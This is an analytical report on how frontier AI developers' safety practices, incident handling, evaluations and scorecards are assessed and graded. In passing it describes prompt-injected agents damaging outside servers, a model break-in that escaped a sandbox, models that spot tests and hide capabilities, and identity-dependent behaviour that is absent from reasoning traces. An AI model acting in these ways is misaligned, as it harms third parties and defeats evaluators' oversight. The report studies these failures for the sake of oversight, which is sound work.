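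A model in training changes in response to reward, so a clumsy response to an incident could reinforce the behavior behind it or teach the model to hide that behavior. In the practices, the agencies also ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes. The problem is specific to training, so general incident guidance for conventional software need not cover it.

The voluntary incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA leave much for the developer to decide. Senior leaders should start or resume a training run only if they are satisfied with the level of risk, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports, but the practices don't define an acceptable level. Each organization also sets its own severity scores, which the agencies list among the areas for future work. Public disclosure should come "as early as feasible," where appropriate,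 so an assessor would struggle to say how many days of delay would fail the item. Notifying a government can also take months. A TechRadar contributor writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

The definition of an incident also leaves out some harm. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't count as incidents. The distinction makes little difference to a company whose server the agent damages. TechRadar carries two further complaints, that the practices are written for the labs rather than their potential victims, and that the list of things to monitor omits accounts, access tokens and similar credentials. The second complaint is partly fair. The practices call for limiting agents' access and revoking any credentials they obtained, but monitoring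 is a separate task. On the first complaint, developers should, under the practices, notify affected parties and set up a channel for their reports, but a company that wants to protect itself from someone else's agent will need other guidance.

NIST may fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the agency's plans to revise its core incident guidance. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and another might cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

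Four days before the US document came out, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) made a similar diagnosis. AISI thinks recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. The post sets out the practices and controls AISI considers most urgent and invites developers to help turn them into best practice that could later inform formal standards. This creates a way for incidents to lead to auditable items, which the US practices largely lack. But AISI does not seek to mandate anything, so for now developers can ignore the post without breaking any rule. On the same day, the UK's AI minister announced plans to cover serious AI incidents and near misses in a cybersecurity bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

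OpenAI also wrote new rules for itself. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. A crosswalk would therefore show a new entry under training but none under internal use. OpenAI addressed the other stages in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment.

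### Was the item missing, or did nobody meet it?

Adding an item to the checklist after an incident helps if no existing item covered the failure. If one did and the developer fell short of it, a new item will probably fail in the same way, and the better remedy is stronger evidence that the developer meets the existing item.

This can be checked for the US practices, because NIST, NSA and CISA tag many of them with the matching control in the Cybersecurity Framework. Eight of the ten entries under technical controls have such a tag, including those on limiting agents' access, restricting their network connections and shutting them down quickly. A ninth refers to NIST's existing incident guidance, and only the entry on giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task has no reference. A tag means that the agencies see a related older control, but it doesn't show that anyone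 had thought of applying that control to an AI agent under test. Still, most of the technical advice was available in some form before July.

TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. This looks like an unmet requirement. Another checklist item forbidding internet access would not have prevented it, but trying to load a web page from a test machine would have revealed the problem.

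AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose, to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. The connection worked as intended, but the institute didn't have enough protection for outsiders. Before resuming its riskiest evaluations, AISI committed to tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the evaluations. Real-time monitoring and design review would be useful new checklist items for any organization that gives agents internet access during tests.

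OpenAI's case is harder to classify. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. An assessor who had asked in June whether OpenAI tested its agents in a sandbox could have ticked the item, even though the sandbox was too weak to contain them.

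California's attorney general instead blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If these allegations are true, a more complete checklist would not have been enough, because a company in a hurry can neglect the added items too.

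### Whether longer lists spread assessors too thin

Closing gaps makes lists longer, and assessors do not get more time to match. SaferAI's list already has 65 items. The US document has ten practices, but the first alone contains ten entries. If an assessor had 200 hours for one developer (an invented figure), each of 65 items would get about three hours. Doubling the list to 130 items would close some gaps but weaken the evidence on every item, because each would get about an hour and a half, which may be enough to read a policy but not to find out whether anyone follows it.

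Assessors don't have to give every checklist item equal time. Ziosi and colleagues favor using a quick check to decide whether a longer one is necessary, as some companies already do for their models. Microsoft, for example, looks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and investigates in depth only if it finds them. An assessor could treat checklist items the same way. In a 200-hour assessment, spending half an hour on each of 130 items would take 65 hours. That would leave 135 hours for the items that raise concerns, or nine hours each if there were 15.

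A crosswalk also saves time, because an assessor who has already examined a company's access controls can reuse most of that work for the matching entry on AI agents. But the assessor still has to confirm that the controls extend to the test environment. The agencies similarly save work by allowing one risk assessment to cover several training runs.

The objection is strongest against items that drafters add because a developer failed to meet an existing one, since these take up an assessor's time and cover nothing new. It is much weaker against an item for a risk the list omits, because assessors will spend no time on that risk however many hours they have per item. For testing, it would help a lot to add one screening item on whether any agent under test can reach a computer that the developer does not control. The assessor should try the connection rather than accept the developer's answer,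 because at Anthropic the people running the tests apparently thought the answer was no.

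## Benchmarks and test reports as evidence for an item

An assessor can check in a few minutes whether a test machine has an internet connection. It is much harder to check a developer's claim that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, because the evidence is usually a benchmark score in a model report (also called a model card or system card).

The simplest approach is to record what the company published. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, records the length of their documents. One 17-page model card has eight pages on frontier risk evaluations and half a page on external evaluations, while another company's 22-page technical report has nothing on safety evaluations. Page counts can distinguish companies that published results from those that did not, but they don't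 measure the quality of the tests.

### How a score comes to support an item

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and illustrates it with sample text from an invented model report. The imaginary developer worries that a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree will try to make a dangerous pathogen. It assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so it gives the model multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting lab work. Human novices score 60%. If the model scores lower, the developer treats this as strong evidence that the model cannot troubleshoot like an expert. A higher score is only minor evidence that it can, and leads to more testing.

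Suppose a model scores 54% on a test for a dangerous capability. The developer reports that the capability is absent, and the assessor marks the item as met. That mark depends on the quality of the test, the effort put into getting the model's best performance, the threshold, and the report.

The test may not measure what an attacker needs. In the example, about 30% of the questions focus on techniques that most attackers would probably not use. Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than guiding someone through real laboratory work. This difference in difficulty supports the developer's argument when the score is low, because a model that fails the easier task will probably fail the harder one. It also makes a high score difficult to interpret.

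Testers have to push the model hard enough to show what it can do, a process researchers call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the testers wrote poor prompts, or that the model refused to answer because of its safety training. McCaslin and colleagues object to reports that give results only for models with safeguards in place. Such a model may look harmless until someone finds a way around the safeguards, called a jailbreak.

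A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes. Chance also matters when a score is close to the threshold. For example, suppose a model gets 26 of 48 test questions right, or 54%. If the questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%. If the threshold is 60%, this result doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below it. The developer would need roughly 380 questions to cut the margin to five points.

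Readers can catch these problems only if the report gives the details. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who missed it and compared the score with results on the original version would draw the wrong conclusion.

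### Checklists for the tests themselves

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices covering the whole benchmark life cycle. It found large differences in quality and significant problems in commonly used benchmarks, so an assessor cannot treat popularity as a sign of soundness. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results, so readers cannot tell a real difference from luck, and most made their results hard to replicate. The team turned its findings into a checklist of minimum requirements for benchmark developers and keeps a public repository of its assessments.

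Tests of AI agents need extra checks. An agent works through a task in many steps, for example by editing a program until it runs, and there may be many correct ways to finish. The test's builders must find a way to accept all of them and reject everything else. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for such tests. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the checklist's reporting requirements include disclosing a benchmark's limitations, explaining how its builders dealt with them, and explaining how to interpret the results.

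Both checklists are mainly for people who build tests. A developer can choose an excellent benchmark and still run it badly or describe it in only two sentences.

### What a test report should contain

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers this last step. They based their draft on an earlier checklist and on shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, then revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

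| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, and the safeguards active during testing |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score, and the number of test runs |
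| Baseline performance | 5 | How well humans did, or why a human comparison would not make sense |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. For half credit on the first example in the table, a developer must state whether the score could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues chose this concrete wording to discourage superficial compliance and to help different graders reach the same result. Five people graded two model reports using a late draft of the criteria, which the team then clarified.

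Only the model report counts as evidence. If a benchmark's paper gives human scores and the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule lets outsiders find all the evidence in one place. A developer can withhold details that might help an attacker and still get credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

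*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. The reports came out before STREAM, so they reflect what developers chose to disclose without its guidance. Some developers already give more detail to government institutes in private, but public reports let a wider range of experts find mistakes.

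A high STREAM score shows that a developer reported an evaluation clearly, not that the evaluation was good or that the model is safe. A developer can get full marks for a deeply flawed evaluation by describing it clearly enough for outsiders to see the flaws. That still helps an assessor, who can then reject the evidence. Version 1 is limited to benchmarks and does not fully cover red-teaming or studies of uplift (how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools).

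Missing details are also common outside biology. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported benchmark results for AI models, 78% of the results lack at least one setup detail that outsiders would need to rerun the test. Output length is missing most often (77%), followed by the decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word (76%).

### What evaluators leave out about their own work

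A reader with a complete description of a test may still not know who ran it, who paid them or how much time they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this information. The paper uses "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, including one by its developer, which is much broader than Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing.

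The format draws on 25 earlier works and interviews with experts. Evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions, acknowledge limitations, and report six types of context. To see how much of this evaluators already disclose, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each part 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

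| Type of context | What evaluators should report | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | System version, purpose, type of evaluation, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| Methodology | How the test works, why it suits the purpose, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
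| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, a channel for corrections, a summary and definitions | 1.10 |

The average across all parts was 0.86. The Mistral and DeepSeek R1 reports scored lowest, at 0.22, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, at 1.44. Another Google DeepMind document scored 0.56, so documents from the same company could differ widely in how informative they were.

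Evaluators described their tests much better than the conditions in which they ran them. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access or resources, so readers could not tell how much time the evaluators had. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three about their background. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, eight of them comprehensively, and 12 stated at least some assumptions. Four reported whether the work was peer reviewed or quality checked before publication, and five gave the public a way to send corrections.

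Only three reports, all from developers, had anything on integrity, and they mostly covered contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores. The seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American government institutes) scored zero. This is a serious omission, because outside evaluators depend on developers for access to the models. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that this access is voluntary, that people judge evaluators mostly by reputation, and that the time for testing competes with commercial pressure to release.

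The scores measure disclosure, not quality. An evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work and explains why gets full marks for that. Some of the documents, such as the Llama 3 and Gemini papers, also introduce a new model to other researchers, and their writers had little reason to think of them as audit reports. The sample ends in February 2025, so newer reports may be better.

Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, guidelines and company policies and found that most called for models to be assessed but did not consistently specify when, by whom or how. Only eight required or recommended disclosures about integrity, and only two about access and resources.

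Writing longer reports can take time away from testing, which Staufer and colleagues concede could be hard on small organizations. But an evaluator could state many of the missing facts in a sentence each, including how many days the work took, what access the developer gave and who paid. An assessor could reasonably refuse to give full weight to a test result reported without them.

### How tests wear out

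None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings obsolete. Further training of the model could, as could problems with the test, even if its questions stay the same.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the whole set, had faulty test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems and their answers during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Faulty test cases lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, but an assessor has no reason to assume that the two effects cancel out.

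Other tests become so easy that a better model could hardly score higher. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

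METR has a similar problem with its time horizon measurements. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human needs. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its suite could not reliably distinguish a model that can handle 20-hour tasks from one that can handle 200-hour tasks.

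All three tests measure capability, not safety. Success or failure at research mathematics does not show whether a model is dangerous. METR's measure is the most relevant to a safety item, because an agent that can work alone for days could do more damage if it escaped control, but it does not measure whether the agent would try to escape or do damage.

Ceilings are nonetheless a serious problem for safety items. In the laboratory example, only a low score is conclusive, because it rules out the dangerous capability. Once every new model scores above 60%, the test can no longer rule it out for any of them. The developer can then move to a harder test or an uplift study, or argue that its safeguards are strong enough even if the capability is present. An assessor should not accept the old test as sufficient evidence just because the developer still runs it.

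### When a model recognizes the person asking

Results from behavioral tests can also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In RealityTest, AISI's benchmark for whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, question wording explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. If two companies word their questions differently, the difference between their scores may come mostly from the wording.

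Models can also often tell when they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models were surprisingly good at this. A model that detects a test may respond differently than it would in ordinary use, and may sometimes hide what it can do.

In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that who appears to be asking also matters. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that can place the user's email address in the text the model reads. The identities were in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public.

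Claude did four tasks of about 100 questions each for every identity. It predicted its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded other responses and handled borderline harmful requests. The questions stayed the same and only the identity changed, so Zhong and colleagues could compare each person's average with the average for the general public.

The average differences were small but statistically clear. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, put its chances of solving a hard problem 1.5 points lower, and gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests both the name and the employer matter.

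Some individual differences were much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from Emily Bender, a linguist, as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone sought this treatment and think it is almost certainly an accident of training.

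A further test used Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users for 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Monitoring the models' written reasoning would not reliably reveal the effect. The user's identity appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces but in less than 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, although their behavior still shifted.

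These results probably overstate the typical effect. The team chose Claude versions and tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, and its list of AI figures leans toward safety researchers. The team also mostly measured self-reports, grades and responses to fixed prompts, not performance on important tasks. Some more objective tasks showed no effect in the pilot, though Claude did so well on them that there was little room for an effect.

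For a capability score, the finding is a minor concern so far. Even a 1.5-point shift in actual scores would be much smaller than the 14-point margin of error on a 48-question test. But adding questions would shrink that margin without removing this kind of bias. The concern is greater for items on refusals and other safeguards. Many alignment evaluations use invented names and companies, and a model might treat a real official or executive differently. An assessor could ask the developer to repeat part of the test under several realistic identities and report the range of results.

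Auditors disagree about whether to look beyond prepared tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect an observer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not help to anticipate new problems. His objection is decisive for an item about testing before release, since a new model has no ordinary users to sample. After release, auditors could sample real use to check whether the test results still hold.

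## How answers are turned into scores

Assessors weigh the evidence for each item, then combine their judgments into a result. SaferAI gives each company a percentage. Alaga and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommend seven separate letter grades for each safety framework. The Future of Life Institute turns a panel's views into one overall letter grade per company. Small choices in the arithmetic can change which company comes first, and a precise-looking score can hide disagreement between assessors.

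### From 65 items to one percentage

Stelling and colleagues broke each of their 65 items into a short list of things to look for. For the item on qualitative risk tolerance, for example, the framework should set a tolerance for each area of risk. The tolerance could be an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks, but describing a scenario is also enough.

For each company, a researcher then chose one of seven marks between 0% and 100%. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because the team thought distinguishing silence from a bare mention needed more precision than distinguishing the middle levels. As a result, a company that made one vague reference to every item would score 10%, more than Cohere's actual total of 8%. Averaging also treats the marks as measured quantities, although their descriptions only put them in order. A rise from 50% to 75% on one item therefore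 outweighs rises from 0% to 10% on two others of equal weight.

One researcher made the first pass over risk governance, and a colleague scored the other three dimensions. The team then repeated its reviews "until disagreements were minimal." It weighted the items according to its own view of how much each one matters.

Amazon's mark for containment (security measures that stop people from stealing a model) shows how the weights work. Amazon got 90% for describing its measures precisely, including named encryption standards, and 50% for showing that they are sufficient. The first mark counts for 60% and the second for 40%, giving 54 + 20 = 74%. A company's mark for outside verification can replace this average if it is higher, but Amazon's was 0%. Containment makes up about 4.4% of the overall score, so the 74% adds 3.2 percentage points to Amazon's total.

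The four dimensions count equally, and the overall scores run from 8% to 34%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
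| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

All twelve companies got 0% on three items: stating a risk tolerance as a numerical probability times a numerical severity, justifying any departure from other industries' tolerances, and promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Nine got 0% for searching for risks they had not already listed, and the other three got at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as keeping successful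 jailbreaks below 1%. But ten companies scored at least 50% for having a defined way to decide whether to develop or release a model.

Some of these gaps would be much easier to close than others. A company could promise not to interfere with evaluators by adding one sentence to its framework, but a convincing plan against loss of control is harder to write because researchers are still working out what such a plan should contain.

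Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn a good mark for its capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for outside audits even if the auditors have little expertise. They also describe their items as an aspirational benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is currently possible.

### The peer ceiling and the effect of weights

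The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that has the best existing provision on every item. An invented example with two companies and three items shows how to calculate it.

| Item | Weight | Company A | Company B | Better mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Security measures | 30% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Board oversight | 20% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
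| Weighted total | | 50% | 35% | 75% |

Company A leads by 15 points. The two companies could score up to 75% by learning from each other, but neither comes close to that alone.

If the assessor instead weights thresholds at 30% and board oversight at 40%, Company A falls to 34%, Company B rises to 48%, and the ceiling becomes 72%. The ranking reverses, although neither company has changed its framework.

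Different weights could also change the order at the top of SaferAI's table. If risk identification and risk analysis each counted for 35% and the other two dimensions for 15% each, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 32% to 30%. Those weights are defensible, because a company that has not found a risk or decided how much of it to accept will struggle to treat it. But no choice of weights for the four dimensions could put Magic, Naver or Cohere above either leader, because each of the three scores lower in its best dimension than Anthropic or OpenAI does in its worst. The table is therefore much more reliable for separating strong frameworks from weak ones than for ranking companies with similar scores.

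Stelling and colleagues infer from the 54% ceiling that much better frameworks are feasible today. This is plausible, since each provision has already been written by some company. But taking the highest of twelve marks on each item tends to make the ceiling somewhat too high, because it favors marks that were too generous. Adding more companies could raise the ceiling but never lower it.

The best mark on 16 of the 65 items also went only to companies outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The study raises the possibility that the other companies can promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. For example, G42 got 90% for its management risk committee, while no other company got more than 25%. The study discloses that SaferAI, which did the grading, helped write G42's framework. This conflict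 of interest has little effect on the ceiling, which would fall only to about 52% without G42, but it matters more for G42's own third place.

Rankings also depend on which documents a scorecard counts. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's table, but AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI credits Meta for publishing concrete threat scenarios in its framework and marks Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary." AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of safety practices. SaferAI's order is useful for comparing what the two companies have promised, but it is weak evidence of which one does more safety work.

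### Commitments that weakened

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the versions. In February 2025, xAI had committed to letting outsiders red-team its safeguards. By August, it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give qualified outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also weakened a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately, saying instead that it "may" do so. xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing fell.

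Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 described a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no multiple. Version 3.0 also replaces three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allows the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

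OpenAI's Preparedness Framework got worse on one item before SaferAI assessed it. An earlier version set up a workstream to find new categories of risk, but the version SaferAI assessed scored 0% for identifying unknown risks.

A company may simplify a public document while improving what it does internally, or drop an old commitment that it has learned was a mistake. Outsiders cannot tell whether either has happened without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy. Critics can therefore argue with the decision, but the commitment is still weaker. A lower score is fair in all of these cases because outsiders have less to hold the company to, whatever its motive.

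### Seven letters and no total

Alaga and colleagues group their seven criteria under three headings. Effectiveness covers credibility (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it allows for mistakes and surprises). Adherence covers feasibility, compliance and whether the responsible staff have the resources and independence they need. Assurance covers transparency and outside scrutiny. The 21 indicators are prompts for the grader, such as whether the framework has safety margins or whether someone is clearly responsible for implementing it.

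Each grade from A to F combines three judgments: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A framework earns a C if it satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable room for improvement and shows slightly too little effort. These judgments could conflict. If a small company put in great effort but still left major gaps, the grader would have to decide which counts for more. According to the paper, graders may also struggle to tell the middle grades apart.

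The rubric has no weights, and its creators advise against a single overall grade. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five averages 3.6, between a B and a C, even though the company would be faithfully following a plan that doesn't work. The paper suggests that graders who want a total could multiply the scores for the three headings, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero.

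The suggested formula also multiplies each heading's score by a weight. Because the weighted scores are then multiplied together, the weights change every company's total by the same factor and don't affect the ranking. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise the effectiveness score to a power, for instance by squaring it.

Keeping the grades separate also makes sense because the criteria can conflict. A framework that promises very little is easy to follow, so it could do well on feasibility, but SaferAI would give it low marks throughout. The rubric comes closer to assessing whether a framework would work, while a company can see more clearly from SaferAI's list how to improve its score. The paper illustrates the rubric with five hypothetical frameworks, so it does not rank real companies.

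### The AI Safety Index and its changing grades

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Seven volunteer experts assigned the grades using public material and survey answers from the companies that completed the survey. The Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies, and in early 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The independent panel is therefore an important protection against bias, although the Institute still organizes the assessment.

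| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The letters come from the American grade-point scale, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D- 0.7. A company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would still have a C+, and Mistral would be the only company with an F. Neither rule is wrong, but the choice affects headlines about failing companies.

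The overall scores are consistent with a simple average of the six domain scores. If the indicators within a domain also count equally, each existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator, because existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, so this weighting lowers every company's total.

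Both the indicators and the companies graded have changed between editions. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in an earlier edition, so the 2026 list has at least four new ones. The 2024 edition graded six companies, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and the Winter 2025 edition graded eight, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). Adding a company can change another company's rank without changing its score.

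The reviewers' concerns can also change, and a single letter grade cannot separate those changes from changes in what companies do. In 2026 the reviewers flagged the industry's move toward military work as an emerging harm, which reflects both what companies now do and how much the reviewers care about it. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for a change in policy: weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines.

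Some comparisons over time are still possible if the grade boundaries were the same in both editions. OpenAI would then have scored at least 2.3 in Winter 2025 and lost at least 0.02 points since. That minimum drop is too small to be meaningful, and the letter grades alone do not show whether the actual drop was larger. xAI would have scored at least 1.0 and lost at least 0.35 points, which is harder to attribute to a few new indicators. The Institute could make such comparisons much more reliable by also publishing a score based only on the indicators that both editions share.

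Missing survey answers also make the grades uncertain. Four companies did not complete the survey (xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral), including all three that received an F. Their grades may reflect poor safety practices, poor disclosure or both. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it cannot monitor every use of them as a company with a closed service can.

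That objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain the whole grade. A developer can assess a model's risks before releasing it in any form. Stelling and colleagues also found that Mistral was one of six companies that had promised a safety framework at Seoul but not published one. Mistral could have used the survey to explain which indicators do not fit, and Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, says the Institute contacted the company "many, many times."

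eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the Index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Would two assessors give the same marks?

All three schemes rely on judgment, so it matters whether another competent assessor would reach the same result. The simplest measure of consistency is the share of items on which two assessors agree. That share can be misleading, because two people who mark most items "yes" will often agree by chance.

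Cohen's kappa is a common measure of rater agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both assessors marked the same way. Expected agreement is the share they would have marked the same way if each had given as many "yes" marks as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

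Suppose two assessors check the same framework against 20 items. Each marks 14 "yes," and they agree on 16.

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| First assessor: no | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Observed agreement is 16/20, or 0.80. Each assessor says "yes" 70% of the time, so by chance both would say "yes" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and "no" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This counts as moderate agreement under a common rule of thumb.

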